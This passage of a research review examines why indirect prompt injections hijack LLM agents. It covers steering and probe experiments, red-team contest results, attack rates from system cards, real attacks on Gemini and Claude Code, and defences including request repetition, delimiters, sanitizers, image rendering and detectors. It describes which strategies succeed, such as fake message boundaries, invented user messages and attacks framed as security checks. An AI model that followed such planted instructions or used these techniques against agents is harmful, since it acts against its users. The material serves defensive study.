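Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, edited vectors during attacks in AgentDojo. They first used training data from other runs to find a direction that separates hijacked runs from runs in which the model resisted. During an attack, they measured how far the vector's component along this direction, at a chosen place, exceeded its average on harmless prompts, and reduced that excess. The table gives the attack success rate over the same 96 runs for each model.

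| Place of the edit | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84% | 83% |
| Last token before the action | 31% | 33% |
| The injected text | 28% | 30% |
| Last token of the tool output | – | 45% |
| A random token in the context | 83% | 82% |

Whatever makes these attacks succeed is present both in the injected text and at the last position. This would be true wherever the injection appeared in the context, because it has to affect the last position to change the next action. The researchers varied the position of the edit but not the position of the injection, so the table doesn't show whether an injection nearer the end has more influence.

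On Qwen, editing a single position worked less well at layer 24 than at layer 20, mainly in longer runs. Moving the edit to the later layer raised the injection's success rate from 31% to 54% overall. In runs of three or more steps, the rate rose from 39% to 84%, about the overall rate without any edit, while in one-step runs it barely changed. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 held the rate to 32%, and editing at both layers 20 and 22 lowered it to 27%. In long runs, the injection therefore seems to influence the decision through more than one position. Attention to the markers around the tool output also rose between layers 20 and 24, but Yu and colleagues did not identify which parts of the network caused the rebound.

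These edits do not appear to work by correcting role confusion, because the direction that reduced hijacking was not the one for role. The researchers estimated a role direction separately, from commands that the user wanted either carried out or only summarized. Probes distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when quotation marks were misleading. On attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, editing Qwen along the role direction left the success rate near its baseline of 34.6%, while editing along a direction learned from Slack hijackings lowered it to 21.2%. Llama showed the same pattern.

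The role direction did have a large effect in a simpler test, where Qwen had to choose between a weather tool and a calculator. Swapping only the part of the vector along that direction between two prompts changed 82 to 98% of choices when done in layers 18 to 22, and none in layers 8 to 16. Yu and colleagues conclude that role can be read in earlier layers than those where editing it changes the action. But both prompts were genuine user requests, so a signal for role alone should have been the same in both, and swapping it should have had no effect. The direction probably also carries information about which tool to use, so the test is weak evidence that role decides the action.

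### Why the last third of the network matters

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that control whether a model obeys an attack. They told each model to act as a customer service assistant and put attacks in the user's message. When the model complied, they ran it again and replaced the vector at the last prompt token with the average vector from runs in which the model resisted.

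In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a probe could detect an attack as early as the first layer, but patches up to layer 18 had little effect. Patching at layer 24 turned about 90% of compliant replies into refusals. In other models of up to 32 billion parameters, patching also had the most effect in roughly the last third of the layers. Replacing only what layer 24 itself adds to the vector worked far less often, so most of the signal must come from earlier layers. The researchers therefore treat layer 24 as a good place to intervene, not as the place where the model first computes the decision.

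"Late" here means in the later layers of the model, not later in the text. Every patch was at the last prompt token, so the results show the layer by which that position holds a usable signal, but not which earlier text the signal came from.

The same method failed on agents. Wen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another injection benchmark. Patching a single token did no better than adding random noise of the same size. At one layer on InjecAgent, for example, patching stopped 28% of the attacks that had otherwise succeeded, while the noise stopped 31%. Wen and colleagues suggest that an agent's decision is spread over many generated tokens. That seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' AgentDojo results, where edits at a single position lowered attack success by 50 points or more.

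A poor choice of replacement vector may explain much of the conflict between the results. In another test, Wen and colleagues hid injections in retrieved documents on 300 topics. An average over the resistant runs again did no better than noise, apparently because it mostly reflected the mixture of topics. On a smaller set of hidden injections, an average taken from direct attacks stopped 95.5% of the injections, while one taken from the set's own resistant runs stopped 15.9%. The agent tests also used different models, and only 10 AgentDojo attacks on Mistral had succeeded before the vector was replaced.

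### Readable conflicts and poor levers

Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a similar gap between predicting a model's decision from its internal vectors and controlling that decision. When system and user instructions conflicted, a probe at the last prompt token of Llama 3.1 8B predicted which one the model would follow with 97% accuracy, weighting both outcomes equally. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the phrasing of each instruction reached 80%. The vectors can therefore indicate the outcome clearly even in a model that, like this one, nearly always follows the user over the system message.

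The researchers then steered the model on four of the conflicts. Adding the average of four probe directions at layer 12 raised the share of usable replies that followed the system instruction from 13% to 53%. Another direction in the same layer separated the two outcomes better, but adding it raised the share to only 16%.

Even the successful edit may have changed more than which message the model treated as having authority. When the system message asked for plain English and the user asked for JSON, a data format, the steered model followed the system message 85% of the time. When the two requests were swapped, steering almost never worked. An edit that only pushed the model away from JSON would produce the same pattern.

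The system message always came first in these conflicts, so they can't show whether position matters. On Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes trained at the end of the system message did no better than chance elsewhere in the text, and vice versa. This is a problem for anyone testing the effect of position, because a direction found at one position may not measure the same thing at another.

### An earlier tool call as a cue

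The agent's own history can matter too. *Tools of the Trade*, a 2025 Zenity Labs study by Max Fomin, examined one partly successful injection in the small model Qwen3-1.7B and traced the next token back to the text that influenced it. The trace led to the last position, a word in the injection, and the marker that opened the agent's earlier, legitimate tool call. Fomin suggests that the model called a tool again partly because it was repeating a pattern.

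All 544 prompts in the test set contained such a call, so repetition cannot explain why only some attacks worked. Their success depended more on how explicit the injection was and what surrounded it. Tool results with a single text field were more dangerous than those with several, and in one case, adding a separate title field stopped the attack.

Zenity Labs also moved the tool result from the assistant's message to a separate role, which sharply lowered injections' average success rate for every tool. The injection still came after the user's request, so the markers around a tool result can matter a great deal even when the order stays the same. This is consistent with the finding that style outweighs tags in role probes, since a weaker cue can still change what a model does.

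### Recency or a misread source

None of these experiments shows that models give more weight to text because it is recent. The evidence that they misread the text's source is better but incomplete. Userness strongly predicts attack success in one model, but in others, editing a role direction did little to stop real attacks. Nobody has varied position and misreading together, so it is unknown whether position changes the effect of a misreading.

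The closest existing design is in Assefa and Cho's *Hidden Commitment* (2026). They gave Qwen 0.8B two documents with conflicting answers to a question, in both orders, and found a direction inside the model that tracked which document it was using, regardless of that document's place in the prompt. Steering along this direction could raise the second document's share of answers from 51.5% to 74.7% or lower it to 32.2%. However, the signal was clearest while the model was writing its answer, so it may reflect a choice already made. The documents also contained facts rather than instructions.

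A test for injections would move the same span of text while holding its role reading fixed. The possible results fit into one equation, where position runs from 0 at the start of a tool result to 1 at the end:

log-odds of success = a + b × position + c × Userness + d × position × Userness

If b is positive, later text has more influence even when the model doesn't treat any of the text as the user's. A readout biased towards recent text would produce this effect. If c is positive, an attack is more effective when the model mistakes it for the user's text, wherever it appears. If d is positive, that mistake helps the attack more when the attack is near the end.

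Position could also change Userness, which would look like a recency effect in an experiment that doesn't measure Userness. At gpt-oss-20b's coefficient of about 6, a rise of 8 percentage points in Userness would multiply the odds of success by 1.6. That is as large as the advantage of the end over the start that Guo and colleagues found for GPT-4o, although the coefficient may differ between models.

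In the library example, a researcher would test the planted line at the top and then at the foot of the April newsletter, editing the vectors at the line's own tokens so that its Userness was the same in both places. If the line still worked better at the foot, the role reading could not explain the difference. If the advantage disappeared, the role reading would be the likely cause. Repeating the comparison at a low and a high level of Userness would give an estimate of d.

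To check the edit, the researcher would have to confirm that raising Userness at a fixed position makes the attack succeed more often and that a random edit of the same size does not. They would also have to measure Userness again in later layers, since the network could restore the original reading from unedited tokens.

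## Red-team contests, developers' tests and real attacks

Most of the experiments on position used fixed attacks written from a few templates, whereas real attackers keep revising their text until something works. Contests, developers' own tests and attacks on products show that tool results can hijack agents, and how often persistent attackers succeed. But they rarely try the same text in two places, so most of them can't measure the effect of position.

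### 272,000 attempts at fixed places

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan held in late 2025 with government AI institutes and several AI developers. The 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents with specialised tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer from screenshots. Each scenario started partway through a conversation and had one marked place for the attacker's text, such as a product review or a code comment. Participants could read the conversation first and knew exactly which action they had to cause. In one scenario, the user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker's text is in the body of a marketing email. The goal is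 to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and give the user no hint of it in its final reply.

A model's attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by all attempts against it, including those that participants never submitted for judging. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5%. The rates were 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2. Gray Swan asked vendors to turn off any filters they normally add, so these rates describe the models without that protection.

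These rates understate how often agents took the harmful action, because an attack did not count as successful if the agent revealed it to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed both checks, for a success rate of 0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 24% of the attempts in which it took the action passed both checks, so it must have taken the action in roughly 2% of attempts.

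A persistent attacker can also succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four were a pilot), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes grew roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas that worked.

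More capable models were not clearly easier to attack, whereas in the 2024 AgentDojo tests they were. Across the 13 models, attacks succeeded slightly less often against those that scored higher on a hard science exam, but this could easily be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3).

The marked place never moved within a scenario and was always in the last segment of the prepared conversation, so the contest can't be used to compare early and late placement. But late placement is far from enough to hijack an agent, since Opus 4.5 resisted nearly all of the text placed there, even from attackers who could see the whole conversation.

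### Imitating a newer message

Participants couldn't move their text, but they could make it look as if a new message started inside the tool result. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Attempts with fake message boundaries succeeded 4.0% of the time, and those with invented user or assistant messages 3.7%, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. The most successful strategy, at 4.3%, was imitating the model's own reasoning. Emotional appeals succeeded least often, at 1.6%.

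These differences are small, and the average attempt used about four strategies at once, so they are weak evidence about any single strategy. A second test, in which Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, gives somewhat better support. Attacks with fake boundaries or invented messages were among the three most successful types, with success rates of around 30%.

This fits the WhoWins finding that message boundaries affect which instruction a model follows. An invented user message might work because the model tends to answer the latest message, or because it mistakes the text for the user's. Either way, an attacker may get some of the benefit of a new message without controlling the real message boundaries.

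Moving the saved attacks to an earlier place and running them again would give a biased test of position, because participants had tuned every attack to work in its original place. Some of the attacks also failed when Gray Swan repeated them on the same model in the same place. A fair contest would assign participants to different positions at random and give them the same number of attempts at each.

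Gray Swan has held further rounds that could include such a comparison. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a three-week bounty for injections against agent software in commercial use. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest that covered 22 models and 44 scenarios but let participants attack through the chat as well as tool results.

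### Rates that developers publish

Developers publish injection rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The Decoder reported results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and Digital Applied (2026) reported the coding result for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The figures for OpenAI's models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

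| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 3.77% |
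| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 2.87% |

Anthropic has since released newer Claude models. Its September card describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model on an indirect injection benchmark, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to these models on November 9.

The rows of the table can't be ranked against each other because the tests measure different things. If attempts are independent and all scenarios are equally hard, a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts means about 0.13% per attempt. If the coding figure of 0.41% were the rate per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time (1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰). If it were instead the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the attacker would fail in more than 99% of scenarios.

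Safeguards can change a rate even more. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a browser attack success rate for the older Claude Opus 4.6 of 80.41% without Anthropic's extra protections and 7.43% with them. A low published rate can therefore be due to a product's safeguards, even if the underlying model is easy to hijack.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol against direct injections, in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, and indirect ones. The model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find successful injections. It failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, about 75 times the rate. In an ordinary chat, a direct injection is also in the newest message, so late position alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The two kinds of test also differ in their goals and settings, so the gap doesn't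 measure the effect of message role either.

In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the attacker doesn't know the conversation, so the same injection has to extract private information from many different conversation histories. This makes the attack harder, but SecurityWeek reported that an automated attack in an email scenario still succeeded 99.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% on Gemini 2.5. Both rates are far above the 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gray Swan's contest, partly because Google scores injections after a program has refined them, while the contest also counts every failed draft.

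Gemini 4 appears to be much harder to attack. In November 2026, the security company PromptArmor published *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, and described it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but its description implies that Gemini 4 Carbon resisted every attack in the other benchmarks the company knew of.

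### What a score of zero means

A score of zero applies only to the attacks tested. Even if the 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5 were a random sample of real ones, a model vulnerable in 2.3% of real scenarios would still have a 5% chance of passing all of them.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an outside test that Anthropic commissioned of Claude Code's Auto Mode. This mode replaces most requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of runs.

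In Rehberger's attack, the user asked for a summary of a web page, and the site was set up so that the agent's own reasonable steps led it to run the attacker's code. The attack contained no instruction to do anything harmful, so the position of a planted instruction couldn't have mattered. A model that ignored every instruction in tool results could still be vulnerable to such an attack.

### A log line and a calendar invitation

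Tenable, a security company, found two ways to plant text where Google's Gemini products would read it. In the first, an outsider could send a request to a web service and put text in the details that the sender's software supplies, some of which are logged. When someone later asked Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's helper for managing cloud services, to summarise the log entry, the model read the attacker's text. In the second, Tenable placed a query in the victim's search history, which Gemini's search personalisation later read.

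Nassi, Cohen and Yair planted text in emails and calendar invitations. A Gemini assistant read the text only when the user asked about their messages, events or files. The text could then make the assistant switch on home appliances, start a video call that recorded the user, or reveal the user's location. Google added protections after the researchers reported the attacks, and the researchers judged that these lowered the risk to between very low and medium.

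In both cases, the attacker wrote the text before the user made the request, perhaps days earlier. But a recency effect depends on the order in which the model reads text, and the attacker's text comes late in that order because the agent retrieves it after receiving the request.

An injection can also work when other text follows it in the context. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) placed automated attacks inside AgentDojo's emails and documents and hijacked GPT-5 in about 30% of cases when allowed four independent attempts.

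### How much an outsider can choose

An outsider's text arrives in the newest message, but its place within that message depends on how the tool sorts and cuts its results.

Suppose a mail tool returns the ten newest emails, each 200 tokens long, and one of them contains an injection. The table shows how much other email text follows it.

| Emails that arrived after the planted one | Newest email listed first | Oldest email listed first |
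|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 tokens | 0 tokens |
| 4 | 1,000 tokens | 800 tokens |
| 9 | 0 tokens | 1,800 tokens |
| 10 | Not returned | Not returned |

When the tool lists the newest email first, a newly arrived injection is at the top of the result, as far as possible from the model's decision. Later emails push it down to last place, and the next one pushes it out of the result. When the tool lists the oldest first, the injection is last when it arrives, but only until the next email comes. The attacker can choose when to send the email but can't control what other emails the user receives or when the user asks about them.

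A calendar gives an outsider more control over position, because whoever sends an invitation chooses the event's date. If the tool lists the week's events by starting time, an event late on the last day will probably come last, but it may be left out if the tool returns only the next few events. An outsider who gets text into a log line has less control over where it appears in a longer list, because every later request to the service adds another line. Sorting has no effect when the model summarises only one entry.

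Long pages create a similar trade-off, because a program may keep only the first or last part of a page and so remove an injection at the other end. Guo and colleagues found that injections against GPT-4o succeeded 39.5% of the time at the start of a text and 51.2% at the end. At those rates, an attacker would gain from using the end only if the agent read it more than 77% as often as the start (39.5/51.2). With GPT-5.4's rates in the coding tests, the figure is 97%, so even a small risk of being cut off would cancel the advantage.

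## Reordering, marking and cleaning tool results

An attacker has little control over where an injection ends up in the context, but the developer has a lot. The developer's program can add text after a tool result, mark the result as untrusted, or change it before the model reads it. Adding text after the result is the most direct test of whether recency matters. If injections succeed because they come last, putting something else last should stop many of them.

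### Repeating the request

The simplest version repeats the user's request after every tool result. Researchers often call it sandwiching, because the untrusted text ends up between two copies of the request. In the library example, the program would add the task line again below each newsletter. Leaving out the few marker tokens around each copy, the distances change like this:

| Line | Tokens to the decision, no repetition | Tokens to the decision, with repetition |
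|---|---|---|
| Original task line | 3,565 | 3,615 |
| Planted line | 390 | 415 |
| Last copy of the task line | – | 5 |

With a distance penalty of 1/256 per token, the planted line had about 240,000 times the weight of the task line. Repeating the user's request in the newest message gives the last copy of the task line about five times the weight of the planted line. The change would also favour the user if the model tends to answer the newest message, but it would make no difference to a model that reliably ranks roles.

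AgentDojo's first tests, in 2024, included this defence, and later studies have used the same benchmark and its "important message" attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) gives results for GPT-4o, and *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) gives results for three open models. The table also shows how many tasks the agents completed without an attack, and results for delimiters, a defence that marks tool results as untrusted.

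| Model | Attack success, no defence | Request repeated | Delimiters | Tasks completed, no defence | Request repeated | Delimiters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 27.8% | 41.7% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 71.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 14.8% | 23.3% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 11.8% | 13.2% | 49.5% | 54.6% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 16.9% | 25.1% | 83.5% | 77.3% | 80.4% |

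Repetition cut successful attacks on each model by 43 to 52%, close to the reduction that Sakib and colleagues found on banking tasks. Repetition lowered the attack success rate only from 56.1% to 52.7% on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks to which Bhagwatkar and colleagues added attempts to steal data.

The AgentDojo results fit a recency effect but don't prove one, because repetition also restates the task. Even without an injection, three of the four models completed more tasks with repetition, although the gains were only a few tasks out of 97. The similar reductions in successful attacks across models also count against a pure recency account. Order strongly influenced Qwen 3 in WhoWins but only weakly influenced gpt-oss, so if recency were the only cause, repetition should have helped Qwen3-32B much more than gpt-oss-120b. It removed 43% of the successful attacks on Qwen3-32B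 and 44% on gpt-oss-120b.

Repetition also does little when the injection doesn't conflict with the request. The AgentDojo attack asks the agent to do something else *before* the user's task, so the agent can do both. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as prerequisites and completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

### A reminder before the text or after it

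A better test would restate the task the same number of times in both conditions and change only the restatement's position. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, came close to this. They gave small chat models a question and a document. The start, middle or end of the document contained an injected instruction, such as one to reply with only a link. Each condition had 900 documents.

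Two of their defences restate the question. One does so before the document, along with a warning that malicious users may try to change the instruction. The other does so after the document, with a reminder that this is the task. The table gives attack success rates for plain injections. (The caption in the paper swaps the names of the two defences, apparently by mistake.)

| Model | Injection | No defence | Restated before, with warning | Restated after |
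|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Start | 4.1% | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| | Middle | 5.7% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| | End | 46.9% | 39.1% | 10.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | Start | 26.8% | 24.4% | 19.0% |
| | Middle | 16.4% | 16.0% | 11.2% |
| | End | 47.4% | 41.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Start | 4.0% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| | Middle | 16.4% | 11.8% | 8.7% |
| | End | 63.8% | 52.8% | 13.0% |

For injections at the end, restating the question afterwards cut successful attacks by 49 to 80%, while restating it beforehand cut them by only 13 to 17%. The late restatement helped much less against injections at the start, with little or no effect on the two Llama models. This suggests that it does more than remind the model of the task, because a reminder alone should have helped about equally wherever the injection was, and should have worked nearly as well when placed early.

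This is good evidence that order matters for these models, but they are small, date from 2024, and answered questions without using tools. The question and the document were also in one message, so the result isn't evidence about message boundaries. The two restatements are also worded differently, which could explain some of the result.

Repeating the user's question after the document worked less well as a defence when the injected text contained a false boundary. One such attack adds an invented reply to the user's question, then what looks like a new instruction. When placed at the end of the document, it succeeded 96.4% of the time on Qwen2 7B without a defence and 54.1% of the time with the question repeated.

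### Marks and warnings

Delimiters are special marks that the program puts around each tool result, leaving any injection in place. The system prompt tells the model to ignore instructions between the marks. Researchers call this and related methods spotlighting. In the AgentDojo results above, delimiters stopped fewer attacks than repetition did on all four models. On τ-bench, they lowered the success rate only from 56.1% to 52.6%.

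Nguyen and colleagues compared several defences on a stress test drawn from *INFUSE*, with 20 attacks, five models and up to ten tasks selected because agents were especially vulnerable on them. Because of this selection, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time on average without a defence, compared with 19.6% on the full benchmark.

| Defence | What changes | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 58.2% |
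| Hardened prompt | Task in brackets, warning, reminder after every result | 14.3% |
| Delimiters | Typed marks around each result, then a reminder | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing | The agent's own model rewrites each result neutrally | 41.9% |
| Llama Guard | A classifier blocks suspicious results | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | A classifier blocks suspicious results | 43.8% |

The hardened prompt puts the original task in brackets and tells the model to follow only the bracketed text and ignore any instructions it meets later in files or program output. The program then adds a short reminder of this rule after every result. Delimiters did much better here than in AgentDojo, and here they also came with a reminder after the untrusted text, so both defences put trusted words last. The researchers didn't test either defence without its reminder, so it's unclear how much the reminder contributed. In Chen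 and colleagues' experiments, an early warning did little against late injections, which suggests that repeating it may matter.

With the hardened prompt, the share of tasks completed rose by 42.4 points on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and by 8.6 on GPT-4o-mini, but fell by 16.9 on Gemma 3 12B. Paraphrasing made attacks slightly more successful on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because a neutral rewrite can keep the instruction but remove the signs that it is suspicious.

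These figures are rough. For four of the five models, the researchers ran the hardened prompt, delimiters and paraphrasing on only seven of the ten tasks, so some comparisons mix different tasks. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had succeeded, and in a sample weighted towards disputed cases, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which human annotators found that the agent had complied. These problems alone can't explain a fall of 44 points, but they might explain the gap between 14.3% and 25.7%. Training can also help the model separate instructions from data, without any change to the prompt.

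### Cleaning the result

A program can also try to remove the injection before the agent reads it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues placed two filters between the agent and its tools, each of them a language model with its own prompt:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. The first filter, the Minimizer, compares the call with the user's task and removes private information that the tool doesn't need.
3. The tool runs.
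4. The second filter, the Sanitizer, reads the result alongside the user's task and rewrites it without any planted instructions.
5. The agent reads only the rewritten result.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the Sanitizer alone lowered the attack success rate from 57.7% to zero. It reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 83.0% to 74.1%, but raised the share completed under attack from 50.0% to 69.2%. With the Minimizer alone, 18.2% of attacks still succeeded, since it mainly stops data theft. On τ-bench, the Sanitizer again stopped every attack, without reducing task completion.

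The Sanitizer is still somewhat vulnerable, because it also reads the injection. In the library example, the planted line could make it translate the April newsletter into French. But it can only change text, while a hijacked agent can send emails or delete files.

Yu and colleagues keep only the parts of a result that the task needs. Before a tool call, a model specifies the expected data, its format and plausible values. After the call, the model extracts only the data that fits. An agent that needs an email address gets the address without the contact's notes field, where an injection might be.

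This doesn't work when the task needs a long passage, such as an email to summarize. The researchers then show the passage to a model and see whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, they ask the model to remove the words that triggered the call. With both steps, the important-message attack succeeded in at most 0.53% of cases on any of the three models. But Qwen3-32B completed only 45.4% of its tasks when nobody attacked it, down from 83.5%, and all three models completed fewer tasks under attack than with no defence.

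For the library's request, the program might extract only the title, date and place of each event. This would remove the planted line about French, but an invented event would pass. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this gap. If a user asks the agent to pay a doctor and an attacker has planted a false email address for that doctor, the address has the right format and the agent makes no unauthorized tool call. As with Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, the position of a planted instruction makes no difference.

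### Turning the text into an image

In *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026), the program draws every tool result as black text on a white background and sends the agent the picture, without changing the content. The operator policy, the user's request and the tool descriptions stay as text.

The idea comes from a harmless experiment with 21 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as replying in French or in German. One instruction in each pair was text and the other was an image, and the experiment tested both orders. Six models followed either kind almost perfectly on its own, but when the two conflicted, they followed the text between 2 and 300 times as often as the image. In this test, whether an instruction was text or an image had a far larger effect than any advantage from coming last.

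Rendering text as a picture also helps test the effect of position in agents, because the injection keeps its wording, role and place in the order of messages. With fixed attack templates on AgentDojo, rendering lowered the success rate from 83.1% to 41.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 50.8% to 12.3% on Kimi K2.6 and from 29.2% to 7.7% on GPT-5.4 mini. As in Gray Swan's contest, late position alone wasn't enough. However, a picture can use a different number of tokens from the text it replaces, so the distances in tokens aren't identical.

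The researchers attribute the effect to training that teaches models to obey text. Instruction training raised the success rate of text injections on Qwen3.5-9B from 2.4% to 69.0%, but raised the rate for image injections only from 0% to 4.8%. When they trained three other models on harmless instructions in images, the success rate of image injections rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. The defence could therefore weaken as models learn to take more instructions from images, and it offers no protection when the untrusted content is already an image, such as a screenshot.

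Rendering also makes exact copying harder, and a single misread character can make an edit fail. On a set of real software repairs, rendering lowered GPT-5.4 mini's completion rate from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 66% to 57%, while Kimi K2.6 was unaffected.

### Detectors and position

A detector reads a tool result and flags it if it seems to contain an injection. Position can matter here for a different reason, because the detector may work best on the positions it was trained on. Chen and colleagues trained some detectors on injections at only the start, middle or end of a document. Those trained on the start or the end did well there but missed many injections elsewhere, while those trained on the middle generalised better. Training on all three positions worked best.

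A model trained to copy out the injected instruction so that a program could delete it had a similar weakness. The version based on Qwen2-1.5B removed at least 94.7% of injections at the end of a document for every attack tested. When the attack included an invented reply, it removed at most 67.8% of injections at the start or in the middle.

This filter can make the middle a better position for an injection than the end, so an attacker who knew about it would avoid the end. Without a defence, the invented-reply attack on Qwen2 7B succeeded 96.4% of the time at the end and 78.0% in the middle. With the filter, those rates fell to 2.4% at the end and 43.9% in the middle.

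Other detectors depend much less on position. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses the vectors and gradients inside Llama 3.1 8B. It was least accurate for injections in the middle, but by less than half a percentage point. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector for injections that wait for a trigger. At a threshold with no false alarms, it caught 98.6% of those at the start of a passage and 99.2% of those at the end. Scanning the text through a short sliding window probably helps, although the passages were only 100 words long.

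Wording can be a bigger problem than position. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a common detector from ProtectAI gave harmlessly worded instructions an average attack probability of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. Two versions of another detector, Prompt-Guard-2, scored the embedded instructions below 0.01. The library's planted line about French is this kind of instruction.

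A detector that flags too much also keeps the agent from completing its tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested one such detector on GPT-4o. On AgentDojo, it lowered attack success to 8.0% but halved the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 83.0% to 41.5%. On τ-bench, it stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 6.9% of its tasks.

### Attackers who know the defence

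Most of these results come from fixed attacks written before the defence existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises against the defence until something works. To test spotlighting and repeating the request, they used a program that generates variants of an injection, scores them against the defended agent and builds on the best ones.

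AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and repetition, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Human participants in an online contest found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on repetition, though comparing the two defences would require the number of attempts on each.

One successful attack against repeating the user's request presented the attacker's actions as a security check that the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the request only gave the agent more reason to complete the check. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and those that worked without them. So attackers can succeed even if repetition removes an advantage of coming last.

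The Sanitizer resisted attacks better. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked it on AgentDojo's Slack tasks in three stages. Existing attacks never worked, injections disguised as ordinary metadata succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and ten rounds of adaptive revision raised the total to 30.0%. A rival filter that finds and deletes suspected injections had a published attack success rate of 0.5% on the full benchmark, but 75.5% of attacks got past it in this test.

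Zhang and colleagues combined two automated attackers with 144 hours of work by seven human experts. They replayed every attack found, as text and as an image, and counted a banking case as broken if any attack worked.

| Model | Broken with text | Broken with images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
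| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Rendering still helped a lot on the first three models but hardly at all on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The percentages imply only about 42 to 45 cases per model, so the small differences for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are a single case each.

Benchmarks can make a defence look better than it is in other ways too. Many of their attacks use fixed phrases or tags that a filter can easily recognize. Benchmarks that put most injections at the end of a text, as *INFUSE* does, favour defences that add a reminder after the text, because such reminders helped most against injections at the end in Chen and colleagues' tests. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent completes the user's task, so a filter that deleted every tool result would get a perfect score.

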